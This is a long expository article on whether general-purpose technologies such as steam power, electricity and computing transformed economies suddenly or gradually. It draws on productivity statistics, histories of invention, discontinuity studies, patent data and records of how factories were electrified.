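# Gradual and Sudden Transitions in the History of General-Purpose Technologies

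## General-purpose technologies and the meanings of gradual and sudden

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors of an economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts its users to make further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists took up the term in the 1990s in work on long-run growth. Economists and economic historians disagree over whether such technologies change an economy in one decisive event or through a process that lasts decades.

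Electricity shows why the disagreement is hard to settle, since people can agree on the facts and mean different things by "sudden". Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the first large central power station, began supplying customers on 4 September 1882, according to The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *Edison Jumbo Dynamo, 1882*. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to probably a year later. Yet US manufacturers' output per unit of labor and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, and the rate exceeded 5 percent only between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. The change looks sudden if one considers only the 1920s, but it came nearly forty years after Pearl Street opened.

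### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in a paper that circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. They gave such technologies three features, which Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate as follows:

- Pervasiveness: the technology spreads to most sectors.
- Improvement: it gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs.
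- Innovation spawning: it makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used electric motors in factories as one of their examples. The motors cut energy costs and also let engineers design more efficient factories, but the second gain depended on inventive work by the users. Jovanovic and Rousseau caution that most technologies have each feature of a general-purpose technology to some degree, so no sharp line separates general-purpose technologies from the rest.

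Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw drew up longer lists. Their 1998 version has four criteria: wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, potential for use in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with existing or future technologies. (Two technologies are complementary when each makes the other more valuable.) Their later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, lists six. A general-purpose technology has complementarities with the technologies that support it, with those it makes possible, and with some that transform economic, social and political life. It also has no close substitutes, has a wide array of applications, and starts out crude and grows more complex. The condition about substitutes excludes the felt-tipped pen, which the economic historian Alexander Field had given as an example of an innovation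 with general uses but little economic importance.

Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave economic effects out of their six criteria. Jovanovic and Rousseau have also described a general-purpose technology as one important enough to have a "protracted aggregate impact". Under that definition, no general-purpose technology could have a brief impact, which would settle whether the effects were gradual or sudden before anyone looked at the evidence. Bekar and colleagues object that such a definition stops economists from asking when the effects occur and when they do not. They give the example of the laser, which meets all six criteria and has uses from astronomy to retail, but fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. It therefore seems better to define general-purpose technologies by technical features alone. Some economists, including Ristuccia and Solomou, doubt that the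 concept explains growth at all. Their 2014 paper, *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, found no generalized productivity boost from electric power in a comparison of five countries.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists commonly divide a technology's history into three stages. Invention is the first working device, innovation is the first useful product or application, and diffusion is its spread among users. Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traces the first such sequences by economists to the late 1940s and early 1950s. He observes that these sequences have received little critical attention, although critics have long attacked the similar model that runs from basic research to development.

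Electric lighting fits the scheme well. According to IEEE-USA InSight, Edison recalled testing his carbon-filament lamp on 21 and 22 October 1879. The Pearl Street station opened within three years, and lighting took decades more to spread to homes and businesses. But electric power in factories fits badly. Engineers had worked on the dynamo, which turns motion into current, for decades before Edison, and Field holds that the critical innovation for commercial power was the steam turbine. Invention also continued after electricity first drove a factory machine, probably in 1883. In 1885 Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, brought out the first reliable and efficient direct-current motors of more than one horsepower.

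Bekar and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge that no single artefact contains, and that it rarely has a unique date of emergence. The three stages still apply to a single device such as a lamp, a motor or a chip, but they overlap so much for "electricity" or "computing" as a whole that a writer has to say which device each date refers to.

Writers also differ slightly on the dates. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, puts the first central stations in 1881 and the microprocessor in 1970, while Jovanovic and Rousseau give 1882 and 1971. These one-year differences do not affect arguments about decades. In the table, the steam dates before 1800 are British, inventors in Germany and Britain developed the practical dynamo of 1867, and the other entries concern the United States.

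| Technology | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1712 | Thomas Newcomen's engine pumps water from a coal mine |
| Steam | 1769 | James Watt patents the separate condenser, which saves fuel |
| Steam | 1780s | Engines with rotary motion begin to drive mill machinery |
| Steam | about 1870 | Heyday of steam power, as Jovanovic and Rousseau date it |
| Steam | about 1900 | Steam engines provide around 80 percent of factories' capacity for driving machinery, on Devine's figures |
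| Electricity | 1867 | Invention of the practical dynamo |
| Electricity | 1879 | Edison's carbon-filament lamp |
| Electricity | 1882 | Pearl Street station opens |
| Electricity | 1883 | Probable first use of electricity to drive factory machinery |
| Electricity | about 1900 | Electric motors provide about 5 percent of factory drive, on David's estimate |
| Electricity | 1919 | Electricity's share of factory power passes one half, on David and Wright's figures |
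| Electricity | 1929 | The share nears 80 percent; nearly 70 percent of households have a connection |
| Computing | 1945 | Engineers in Philadelphia complete ENIAC, an early electronic computer |
| Computing | 1952 | A mainframe computer predicts the winner of the US presidential election |
| Computing | 1969–1971 | Memory chip and microprocessor |
| Computing | 1980s | Affordable personal computers reach the market |
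| Computing | 1992 | Computing equipment supplies 18.4 percent of the services that US businesses get from durable equipment, against 1.5 percent at most in 1979, on figures that David and Wright cite |

### Total factor productivity

Much of the argument about timing rests on one statistic. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined inputs of labor and capital. If a mill doubles both its workforce and its machinery and weaves twice as much cloth, its total factor productivity has not changed. If it weaves 2.2 times as much, total factor productivity has risen by 10 percent. For a whole economy or sector, economists find the growth rate by subtraction:

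total factor productivity growth = output growth − (labor's share of income × growth of labor) − (capital's share of income × growth of capital)

Devine reproduces the economist John Kendrick's indexes for US manufacturing. From 1879 to 1919 output grew by about 4.5 percent a year, hours of work by 2.9 percent and capital by 6.3 percent (continuously compounded). Assuming capital's share of income was a quarter, total factor productivity grew by 4.5 − 2.2 − 1.6, or about 0.7 percent a year. Output per hour grew much faster, rising by 87 percent over the forty years, but output per unit of capital fell by half. Factories were producing more per worker largely because each worker had much more equipment.

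The residual is the growth that measured inputs do not account for. It includes the effects of better machines and factory layouts, but also errors in measuring capital or the value of new products. Older growth models nevertheless treated technology as a single number that multiplies output, so any technical advance had to raise productivity immediately. Under that assumption, it seemed paradoxical that productivity growth fell in the late twentieth century as computers spread.

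### Four meanings of sudden

Writers on general-purpose technologies use "sudden" in at least four senses: a jump in technical performance, an abrupt change in a growth rate, a short time from first to majority use, and a short time from invention to a measurable effect. Each sense requires a different kind of evidence, and a technology can be sudden in one sense but not in the others.

A jump in a device's performance can be measured by its discontinuity, the number of years of earlier progress that the jump equals. If lamps had been growing 2 percent more efficient each year and a new lamp beat the best old one by 22 percent, the discontinuity would be ten years. A technology can also improve quickly without any discontinuity, if its trend is steep. On Jovanovic and Rousseau's indexes, the price of computers relative to consumer goods fell by a factor of 10,000 in about forty years, or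 about a fifth each year. The relative price of electricity fell by a factor of 10 over roughly the twentieth century, or a little over 2 percent each year.

Breaks in growth rates occur in the economy, and they may come long after any jump in performance. Productivity or output grows along one trend for years, then shifts to a different trend for some time. US manufacturing in the 1920s is one of the clearest examples on record. As far as anyone can tell from national statistics, the laser did not cause such a break.

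Whether the spread of a technology from first to majority use seems gradual or sudden depends on the comparison. Electric motors took about 36 years to go from their first factory job to supplying half of factory power. Devine calls the replacement of steam perhaps the "most rapid and complete" transition in energy use, while David and Wright call the electrification of industry "long-delayed". They give almost the same figures for electricity's share of factory power in 1929, 78 percent and nearly 80 percent. Devine compares the change with other shifts between energy sources, while David and Wright compare it with the gains that the engineering already made possible. Both descriptions fit the adoption curve, since only about 5 percent of factory drive was electric around 1900, after some 17 years, and most of the conversion then took place within three decades.

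Lags are the hardest of the four to pin down, since they depend on the starting date, the year from which a study counts a technology's age. If the productivity surge began in 1919, the lag is 52 years counted from the practical dynamo, 40 from Edison's lamp, and 37 from Pearl Street. Jovanovic and Rousseau wanted an objective rule, so they start from the year in which a technology reaches 1 percent of use in the median industry. For electricity that year is 1894, which gives a lag of 25 years. The rule treats different technologies alike, but it cuts off the slow early years, so it will always yield a shorter lag than a count from the first device. For information technology it gives 1971, which leaves out two decades of mainframes.

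The choice of starting date matters for the best-known comparison in this literature. David observed that in 1900 about as much time had passed since the introduction of the electric lamp and the first central stations as had passed by 1990 since the introduction of the memory chip and the microprocessor. On that count, disappointment with computers in 1990 was premature. Had he counted from ENIAC, the computer would have been 45 years old, older than electric light was when the surge of the 1920s began, and patience would have been harder to justify. There are fair reasons to start from the microprocessor, which made cheap computers possible, but David's case for patience depends largely on that choice.

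### One event or a process

A transition would count as one event if a jump in performance, majority use and a break in productivity growth all arrived within a few years of one another. The choice of which early device marks the start would then make little difference. The gains would also have to come from the device itself, without long complementary investment, meaning spending on the buildings, skills, software and reorganization that a new technology needs before it produces gains. A decade seems a reasonable limit for the whole transition, though this is a matter of judgment. Factory buildings and heavy machinery usually last longer than that, so a change completed within ten years would have required owners to scrap plant that still worked. David and Wright attribute much of the slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s to the fact that replacing serviceable plant was unprofitable.

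A process, by contrast, unfolds in stages over decades. Later stages depend on earlier ones, and nobody can name the year in which the change happened. Bekar and colleagues, for example, say the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that the change between those dates was continuous.

A gradual process can still contain a sudden event, and US electrification seems to be an example. Measured productivity surged in the 1920s, after some forty years of invention, new power stations and experiments with factory layout. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of two largely separate developments, factory electrification and a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended.

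The pace of electrification also varied by country. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories had essentially caught up with American ones in their use of electric power. David and Wright attribute this faster pace to Britain's position as a follower, which let it adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. British productivity growth also rose between the wars, but by much less than American growth had in the 1920s.

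## Records of invention and technical performance

The record of invention is the oldest evidence on whether general-purpose technologies arrive suddenly. It consists of notebooks, patents, surviving machines and their dates, and historians have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same material. Later researchers used measures of performance, such as the light a lamp gives per watt, and their answers depend a good deal on which measure they chose.

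### Historians on how inventions happen

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who put innovation at the centre of his theory of growth, argued that innovation happens suddenly. He thought an entrepreneur introduces a new combination that no series of small adjustments could have reached. His example was that nobody ever got a railway by adding mail coaches. This argument was about innovation rather than invention, which he thought had little economic interest until someone put it to use.

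In *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (1929, revised in 1954), the Harvard economic historian Abbott Payson Usher described invention as "cumulative synthesis", a sequence of four steps. First, someone notices that an existing method is unsatisfactory. Next, the materials and knowledge needed for a solution come together, often by luck. An act of insight follows, and then a long critical revision turns the insight into something that works.

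James Watt thought of the separate condenser suddenly, but about twelve years passed between his noticing the problem and the first commercial engines. While repairing a model Newcomen engine in the winter of 1763–64, he noticed how much steam it wasted. On a walk in 1765, he had the idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He and Matthew Boulton installed their first commercial engines in 1776.

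George Basalla went further in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), arguing that every new artefact descends from an older one. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 had a forerunner in the charka, a hand-cranked pair of rollers that Indian cotton workers had used for centuries. Basalla argued that inventions look like breaks because people forget the antecedents or the inventor conceals them, because nations like to have heroic inventors, and because people mistake a great social change for a great technical one. The last reason seems the most useful for the history of general-purpose technologies, since a modest change to a machine can transform an industry, and later readers mostly hear about the transformation.

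In *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, Alexander Field (1994) observed that technical change adds fairly steadily to the growth of a whole economy, while the methods of a single sector may stay nearly the same for decades or even centuries until a breakthrough arrives, sometimes with little warning. Breakthroughs that reach different sectors at different times would average out in national figures. A general-purpose technology could be an exception, but only if it reaches many sectors at about the same time.

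Joel Mokyr's *The Lever of Riches* (1990) distinguishes two kinds of invention, one sudden and one gradual. A macroinvention is a radical new idea without clear precedent, while a microinvention is a small step that improves, adapts or lowers the cost of a technique already in use. Mokyr credited microinventions with most productivity gains and thought that they respond to prices and demand, whereas macroinventions owe more to individual genius and luck. Small improvements to an old technique run into diminishing returns unless a new idea creates more room for improvement, and a new idea has little economic value until improvements make it profitable. Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned so much fuel that it was practical mainly at coal mines, and about seventy years of improvement passed before steam engines with rotary motion began to drive mills.

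The weak point in Mokyr's scheme is the phrase "without clear precedent". If Basalla is right, almost no inventions qualify as macroinventions, and the remaining differences between inventions are differences of degree.

### An old technology in a new use

Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, tried to reconcile the gradual and sudden accounts with punctuated equilibrium, an idea from evolutionary biology. It holds that species stay much the same for long periods and change quickly around the time a population splits off. Levinthal argued that the critical event in technology is likewise a split, which happens when people apply an existing technology to a new domain. He called this speciation. The technology itself may barely change at that moment.

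A technology changes faster after it enters a new domain, because users there judge it by different criteria and may have far more money to spend on it. A new form of the technology can then develop. Sometimes that form enters other domains and displaces older technologies, and this last stage looks like a revolution to people outside the new domain.

Levinthal's case was wireless communication. Heinrich Hertz built a spark transmitter and a receiver in the late 1880s to test the theory of electromagnetic waves, so he needed a signal he could detect and measure across a room. In the 1890s Guglielmo Marconi and others applied much the same apparatus to telegraphy, where the main criterion was distance, which navies and shipping lines would pay for. Carrying a voice required a continuous wave instead of a train of sparks, and vacuum tubes eventually made continuous waves cheap to produce. Public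 broadcasting, which took off around 1920, needed little new equipment but created a large industry within a few years.

The vacuum tube complicates Levinthal's claim because it was clearly a considerable technical advance. The claim still holds if it concerns the order of events, with the new use coming first and its demands and money then leading to the technical change. His argument also depends on where one draws the boundary of a domain, since wireless telegraphy could count as a new use for Hertz's apparatus or as a better product in the old telegraph business.

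### The electric lamp and the power station

Edison's lamp of 1879 had many predecessors. Humphry Davy had made metal strips glow with a battery at the start of the century, inventors had patented incandescent lamps since the 1840s, and Joseph Swan showed a carbon lamp in Newcastle in the winter of 1878–79. The earlier lamps failed quickly, partly because air left in the bulb consumed the glowing material. Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump of 1865 made a good vacuum possible and so helped set the stage, in Usher's terms, for Edison's lamp.

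Edison's own contribution was a thin filament with high electrical resistance, which reduced the copper needed for wiring. A 100-watt lamp draws 1 amp if its resistance is 100 ohms and 10 amps if its resistance is 1 ohm. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the low-resistance lamp wastes a hundred times as much power in the same wire, or needs a hundred times as much copper to keep the loss constant. With high-resistance lamps, one station could serve a district at a tolerable cost in copper.

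Edison designed the lamp as part of a system modelled on gas lighting, with a central works, mains under the street and a meter in each building. Basalla cited this borrowing as evidence for continuity. Edison's Pearl Street station also had forerunners. A company in San Francisco sold arc lighting from a central plant in 1879, and Edison's associates opened a station at Holborn Viaduct in London some months before Pearl Street.

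Electric lighting also depended on developments that came after the 1879 lamp. That lamp burned for hours, but bulbs lasted more than a thousand hours only with the bamboo filaments of 1880. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) dates the lamp to 1880, a year later than most writers do, because the patent came in January of that year. Pearl Street's direct current could reach customers only within a mile or so. Transformers and alternating current removed that limit from the later 1880s, and large steam turbines cut the cost of generation after 1900. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) reviewed five general-purpose technologies for lessons about 5G mobile networks and found antecedents and complementary developments in every one.

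Electricity also needed inventors in other industries to find uses for it. Lo and Sutthiphisal (2008), in *Crossover Inventions And Knowledge Diffusion Of General Purpose Technologies*, studied such inventions in the late nineteenth-century United States, using patents, census manuscripts, city directories and obituaries to follow the inventors' careers. Contrary to their expectations, living near the inventors of core electrical technology, or living or working where electricity was already in use, had little influence on where the inventions appeared or how soon an inventor produced his first. Suitable education and conditions that favoured invention of every kind mattered more. If that is right, the pace of such invention depended partly on how many technically trained people the country had, and a country cannot raise that number in a year or two. But the evidence covers only patented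 inventions, and a factory owner who rearranged his machines would seldom have filed for a patent.

### The stored-program computer and the microprocessor

A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same memory as its data. It had many predecessors. Offices had used punched-card tabulators since the 1890s, engineers in Germany and the United States built automatic calculators from telephone relays in the early 1940s, and British codebreakers had the electronic Colossus by 1944. ENIAC was also electronic, but its operators set up each new problem by moving cables and switches, which could take days. John von Neumann's report on a planned successor set out the stored-program design in June 1945, and a small test machine in Manchester ran the first stored program in June 1948.

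The stored-program design is perhaps as close to a macroinvention as computing comes. It meant that a machine could be given a new task by writing a program, without changing the hardware. But the design was of limited use without a large, fast memory, and the main memory of the Manchester machine held only 1,024 bits. Reliable magnetic memory, transistors and programming languages such as Fortran (1957) took another decade or so to arrive.

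The microprocessor looks more like Levinthal's speciation. Intel developed its first, the 4004 of 1971, for Busicom, a Japanese maker of desk calculators, and then bought back the right to sell it for other uses. The underlying technique, the integrated circuit, was already more than a decade old. Petralia traces it to the United States in 1959 and notes that some credit Werner Jacobi of the German firm Siemens, in 1949. The 4004 set no performance record, since the minicomputers of the day were far more powerful. Its low price and small size were new, and they let manufacturers put a processor into products that could never have contained a computer. Offices had little reason to buy a microprocessor-based computer until more capable chips arrived, along with software such as the first spreadsheet for personal computers, in 1979.

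Edison's filament and von Neumann's report can be counted as sudden steps, but neither alone delivered a usable technology.

### Two centuries of light and computing

The economist William Nordhaus measured how fast the performance of these technologies improved over periods far longer than the life of any one invention. His study of lighting, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), estimated the price of light itself rather than the price of lamps and fuel. Where no data existed, he took his own measurements, including burning sesame oil in an ancient lamp and recording its output with a light meter.

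A tallow candle in 1800 gave less than 0.1 lumens per watt, about a quarter more than a Babylonian oil lamp from about 3,500 years earlier. By 1992, a compact fluorescent bulb gave about 68, a roughly 900-fold rise that averaged 3.6 percent a year. If the growth rate had one decisive break, it therefore came around 1800, about eighty years before Edison's light bulb.

Edison's lamp appears as a jump in efficiency. On Nordhaus's figures it gave about 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883, ten times as much as the gas lamps of the 1870s. Gas lighting had taken about half a century to double its efficiency, and at that rate a tenfold gain would have taken about 170 years. However, this measure counts only the energy that reaches the lamp, and power stations of the 1880s lost most of the energy in their coal before it became current. Electric light was also more expensive at first. A thousand lumen-hours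 cost about 9 cents by electric lamp in 1883, against about 5 cents for the best alternative in 1880. Electric light became cheaper for customers over the following decades, as the price of current fell and filaments improved.

Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares manual calculation, mechanical calculators, tabulators and electronic machines by computations per second and cost per computation. Depending on the measure, performance had improved since the days of manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, which is more than forty doublings. Progress was slow until the major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. The cost of a computation then fell steeply for decades.

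David's comparison between the dynamo and the computer dated the computer from the microprocessor. A date based on performance would fall in the 1940s, since the microprocessor continued a rapid decline in cost that had begun a quarter of a century earlier.

### Converting jumps into years of progress

Both of Nordhaus's series concern technologies that people already knew to be important. For a wider view, the largest collection of cases is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially revised in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The group looked for jumps in the history of other technologies to get a baseline for judging whether AI might advance in a jump.

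Researchers at AI Impacts estimate a past rate of progress from a series of records, usually treating progress as linear or exponential. They then calculate how many years the latest gain would have taken at that rate and subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, so subtracting the 5 years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the researchers judge the earlier trend clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation.

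How far ahead of its time a technology appears can depend heavily on the trend line used. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy battleships, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But battleships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

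AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of the trends. Twelve trends (32 percent) had a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of these large, robust discontinuities, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes each one.

| Event | Date | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
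| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing, military payload | 351 |
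| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of crossing, military payload | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Few of these events changed an economy. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years. The German army seems to have built the Paris Gun, which could shell Paris from 75 miles away, mainly to frighten the city's inhabitants. The telegraph is the obvious exception, though the first transatlantic cable worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words.

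Some jumps are also artefacts of a threshold that a technology must pass before its progress is recorded. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set transatlantic speed records until they had the range to cross the ocean. The first record, in 1919, therefore reflected sixteen years of steady improvement at once. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, with a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, would have been only six years ahead of the trend in ships if it had been able to make the crossing. Similarly, a general-purpose technology could seem to a given user to improve suddenly if engineers had been improving it steadily for years before it was good enough for that user to adopt.

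Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technical break. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace's possible reasons for the jump include a newly discovered physical process, a huge investment, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass to work. AI Impacts could not show that the weapons delivered more explosive power for the money, but its evidence on cost was weak.

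The cotton gin and the printed book matter far more in economic history, but both look less dramatic by this method. AI Impacts put Whitney's gin only 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. It also found apparent jumps of over a thousand years each in 1747 and 1788, but suspected that these reflected gaps in its knowledge of earlier machines. The small figure for Whitney fits Basalla's view that the gin descended from earlier devices. For books, the study estimated output in western Europe and found that its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after printing arrived. Book prices also fell steeply, but the earlier price trend was too unclear to say confidently whether this was a jump. (The study dates the press to 1492, some forty years too late, but this matters little for figures taken every fifty or a hundred years.) Printing thus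 brought a lasting increase in the growth rate of book output, which a method designed to find single jumps can easily undervalue.

Among measures of a product's features, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, 13 of 16 trends had a discontinuity of at least ten years. Among measures closer to what a product is for, such as cotton cleaned per worker, only 2 of 6 had one, and neither was large. The second group is small, but the difference is what one would expect if a determined builder can push a single feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, whereas usefulness requires many features to improve together.

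The 21 areas do not include the steam engine, the electrification of factories or general computing. The nearest cases are chess programs, telecommunications bandwidth and the maximum intensity of artificial light. Neither of the first two showed a ten-year discontinuity, and the only jump in light intensity came from argon flashes, which use explosives. AI Impacts also thought that radio, Levinthal's example, was unlikely to have brought a jump in the speed of messages. These results give little support to the idea that general-purpose technologies begin with a leap in performance, but nobody has tested the main examples this way. The test may also suit them badly, because it needs an earlier trend for comparison and a first engine has no earlier engines to surpass. A balloon of 1784 was nominally 1,032 years ahead of the trend in altitude, but it is not on the list of robust discontinuities.

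### How common jumps are

AI Impacts chose its trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32 percent is roughly an upper limit on how often jumps occur in technology generally. The forecaster Nuño Sempere looked for a base rate in a less selective list. He took fifty technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, reasoning that its editors had not chosen entries for their suddenness. Working mostly from Wikipedia articles, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably had none.

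Sempere called twelve of the discontinuities big, which is 24 percent of the 50 items on the list. He then supposed that a third of those twelve would pass a stricter test of being large and robust. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10 percent. For technologies that have such a jump at some point, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at about 1 percent.

The guess of one third has some support. Eight of Sempere's technologies also appear in the AI Impacts study. He had rated nearly all of them as plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts confirmed three. With so few cases, the match could easily be chance, and most of the other judgments rest on one person's reading, as Sempere acknowledged.

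Broad categories create a further selection problem. A category such as robotics contains dozens of separate technologies, so it is more likely than a narrow one to include a jump. Electricity and computing are among the broadest categories, so finding a jump within them, such as the one in the efficiency of Edison's lamp, is almost guaranteed and is very weak evidence of how fast the whole field advanced.

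### The patent record

Patents cover thousands of inventions at once, so using them avoids having to choose a single device. In the US patents that Petralia classified, electrical and electronic inventions made up 1.6 percent of the total in 1870, 3.3 percent in 1880 and 6.5 percent in 1890. The share fell to 5.3 percent in 1900 and then rose to 9.6 percent in 1930. Its fastest proportional growth came in the two decades around Edison's lamp, when it doubled about every ten years, long before the productivity surge of the 1920s.

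In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined patents held by publicly traded American companies in the 1920s and the later patents that cited them. Such studies usually measure a patent's generality, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of its citations that come from each technical field. A patent cited only from one field scores 0, and one cited equally from four fields scores 1 − 4 × (1/4)², or 0.75. An invention that prompts others across the economy ought to score high. Electrical patents drew on a wide range of earlier work, but they scored lower on generality than patents in other fields, and Moser and Nicholas rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

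Few economic historians have accepted the verdict that electricity was not a general-purpose technology. Lo and Sutthiphisal contrast it with the many writers who treat electricity as the leading example. Petralia objected to the evidence. Machine-readable patent records begin in 1975, so the test relies on citations made half a century after the inventions. It assumes that direct citations capture the knowledge in a patent and that citing habits stay stable for that long. That seems doubtful. An engineer in 1980 had no reason to cite a motor patent from 1925, even if his device depended on electric motors, and people may stop citing the most general inventions first.

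Similar measures work only partly for computers. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, applied them to three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999, and the patents that stood out were mostly in information technology. Petralia (2020), in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, thought that these indicators still failed to match what theory predicts and proposed new ones that do not use citations. They measure improvement by the growth of patenting, breadth of use by searching all patents for a technology's vocabulary, and complementarity by how often a single patent makes claims in several technologies. Petralia tested them on electrical and computer technologies, which were already the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, so high scores there are at least as much evidence for the indicators as for electricity's status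 as a general-purpose technology.

Patents record what people invented, which may be a poor guide to what firms gained. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön 2007) makes this point against Moser and Nicholas and examines Swedish industry using cointegration analysis, which tests whether two series that drift over time keep a stable relation to each other. Electrification had a clear effect on output per unit of energy in the broad branches of industry that used electricity in several ways. The effect was larger than the calculated effect of changing the energy source alone, which suggests that those firms had changed how they worked.

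## Factory records of electrification

The Swedish evidence suggests that firms gained most from electricity when they changed how they worked. American records describe those changes in detail. From the 1880s, engineers reported on new installations in trade journals and argued about them at meetings of technical societies. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, the longer 1982 version of his study, relies on the journals partly because historians had written little on the subject. Economists have since added state labor reports and census tables, which have less detail on how factories changed but more on what they gained.

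### From steam engine to unit drive

In a typical American factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel "line shafts". These were usually three inches thick, hung from the ceiling, and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter countershafts and then to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Belts to the upper floors ran through holes in the ceilings. Fire could spread through these holes, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers.

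The whole network of shafts and belts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. Devine collected estimates that turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If an engine delivers 100 horsepower with every machine running and the shafts take 50, half the power does useful work. With only a fifth of the machines running, they use 10 horsepower while the shafts still take about 50, so five-sixths of the power is wasted. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory. Operators had to fill the drip oilers every day and tighten the belts as they stretched.

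The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. The owner replaced the steam engine with a large motor that turned the same shafts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a visitor in 1895 found the motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The layout, the flow of materials and the risk of a general stoppage did not change, but the mill could now use power from a dam upriver at Baltic. Small workshops also gained, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. The electrical engineer Louis Bell reported in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, while large plants still did better with steam unless they could draw on cheap power from a distance. Few factories still used a large motor to turn the shafts by the end of the First World War, though a shoe factory in Maine did so until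 1962.

Group drive divided the shafting into short lengths, each with its own motor and set of machines. The mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding argued for it in 1891. The first large example was probably General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Group drive saved energy mainly by letting a factory stop one group of machines while the others worked. A plant that generated its electricity from steam typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal than it would have with direct drive.

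Group drive also changed buildings, because a short shaft could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts from a central engine. Managers could put related operations in one department, which shortened the path of the work. A broken shaft now stopped only one group of machines. Walls and floors no longer needed holes for belts, so many owners paid lower fire insurance premiums.

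Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafting. This sometimes almost doubled the efficiency of power transmission at full load, and no power went into turning idle shafts. But unit drive needed more motor capacity than group drive, often five to seven times as much. Under group drive, twenty machines that each need up to 5 horsepower, but average 1, can share a motor of a little over 20 horsepower. Under unit drive, each needs its own 5-horsepower motor, for a total of 100 horsepower. Lighter buildings and the absence of shafts and belts sometimes offset the extra cost, but unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install.

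The larger effects were on the work itself. Managers could arrange machines in the order of manufacture and move one without disturbing the rest. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. With no belts overhead, electric cranes could travel anywhere in the plant, and workers could carry portable power tools to a large workpiece instead of hauling it to a machine. Skylights became practical, and the air was cleaner because no shafts threw off oil and dust. Machines ran at a steadier speed because belts no longer slipped. A breakdown stopped only one machine, and a firm could extend the building without halting production to rehang shafts.

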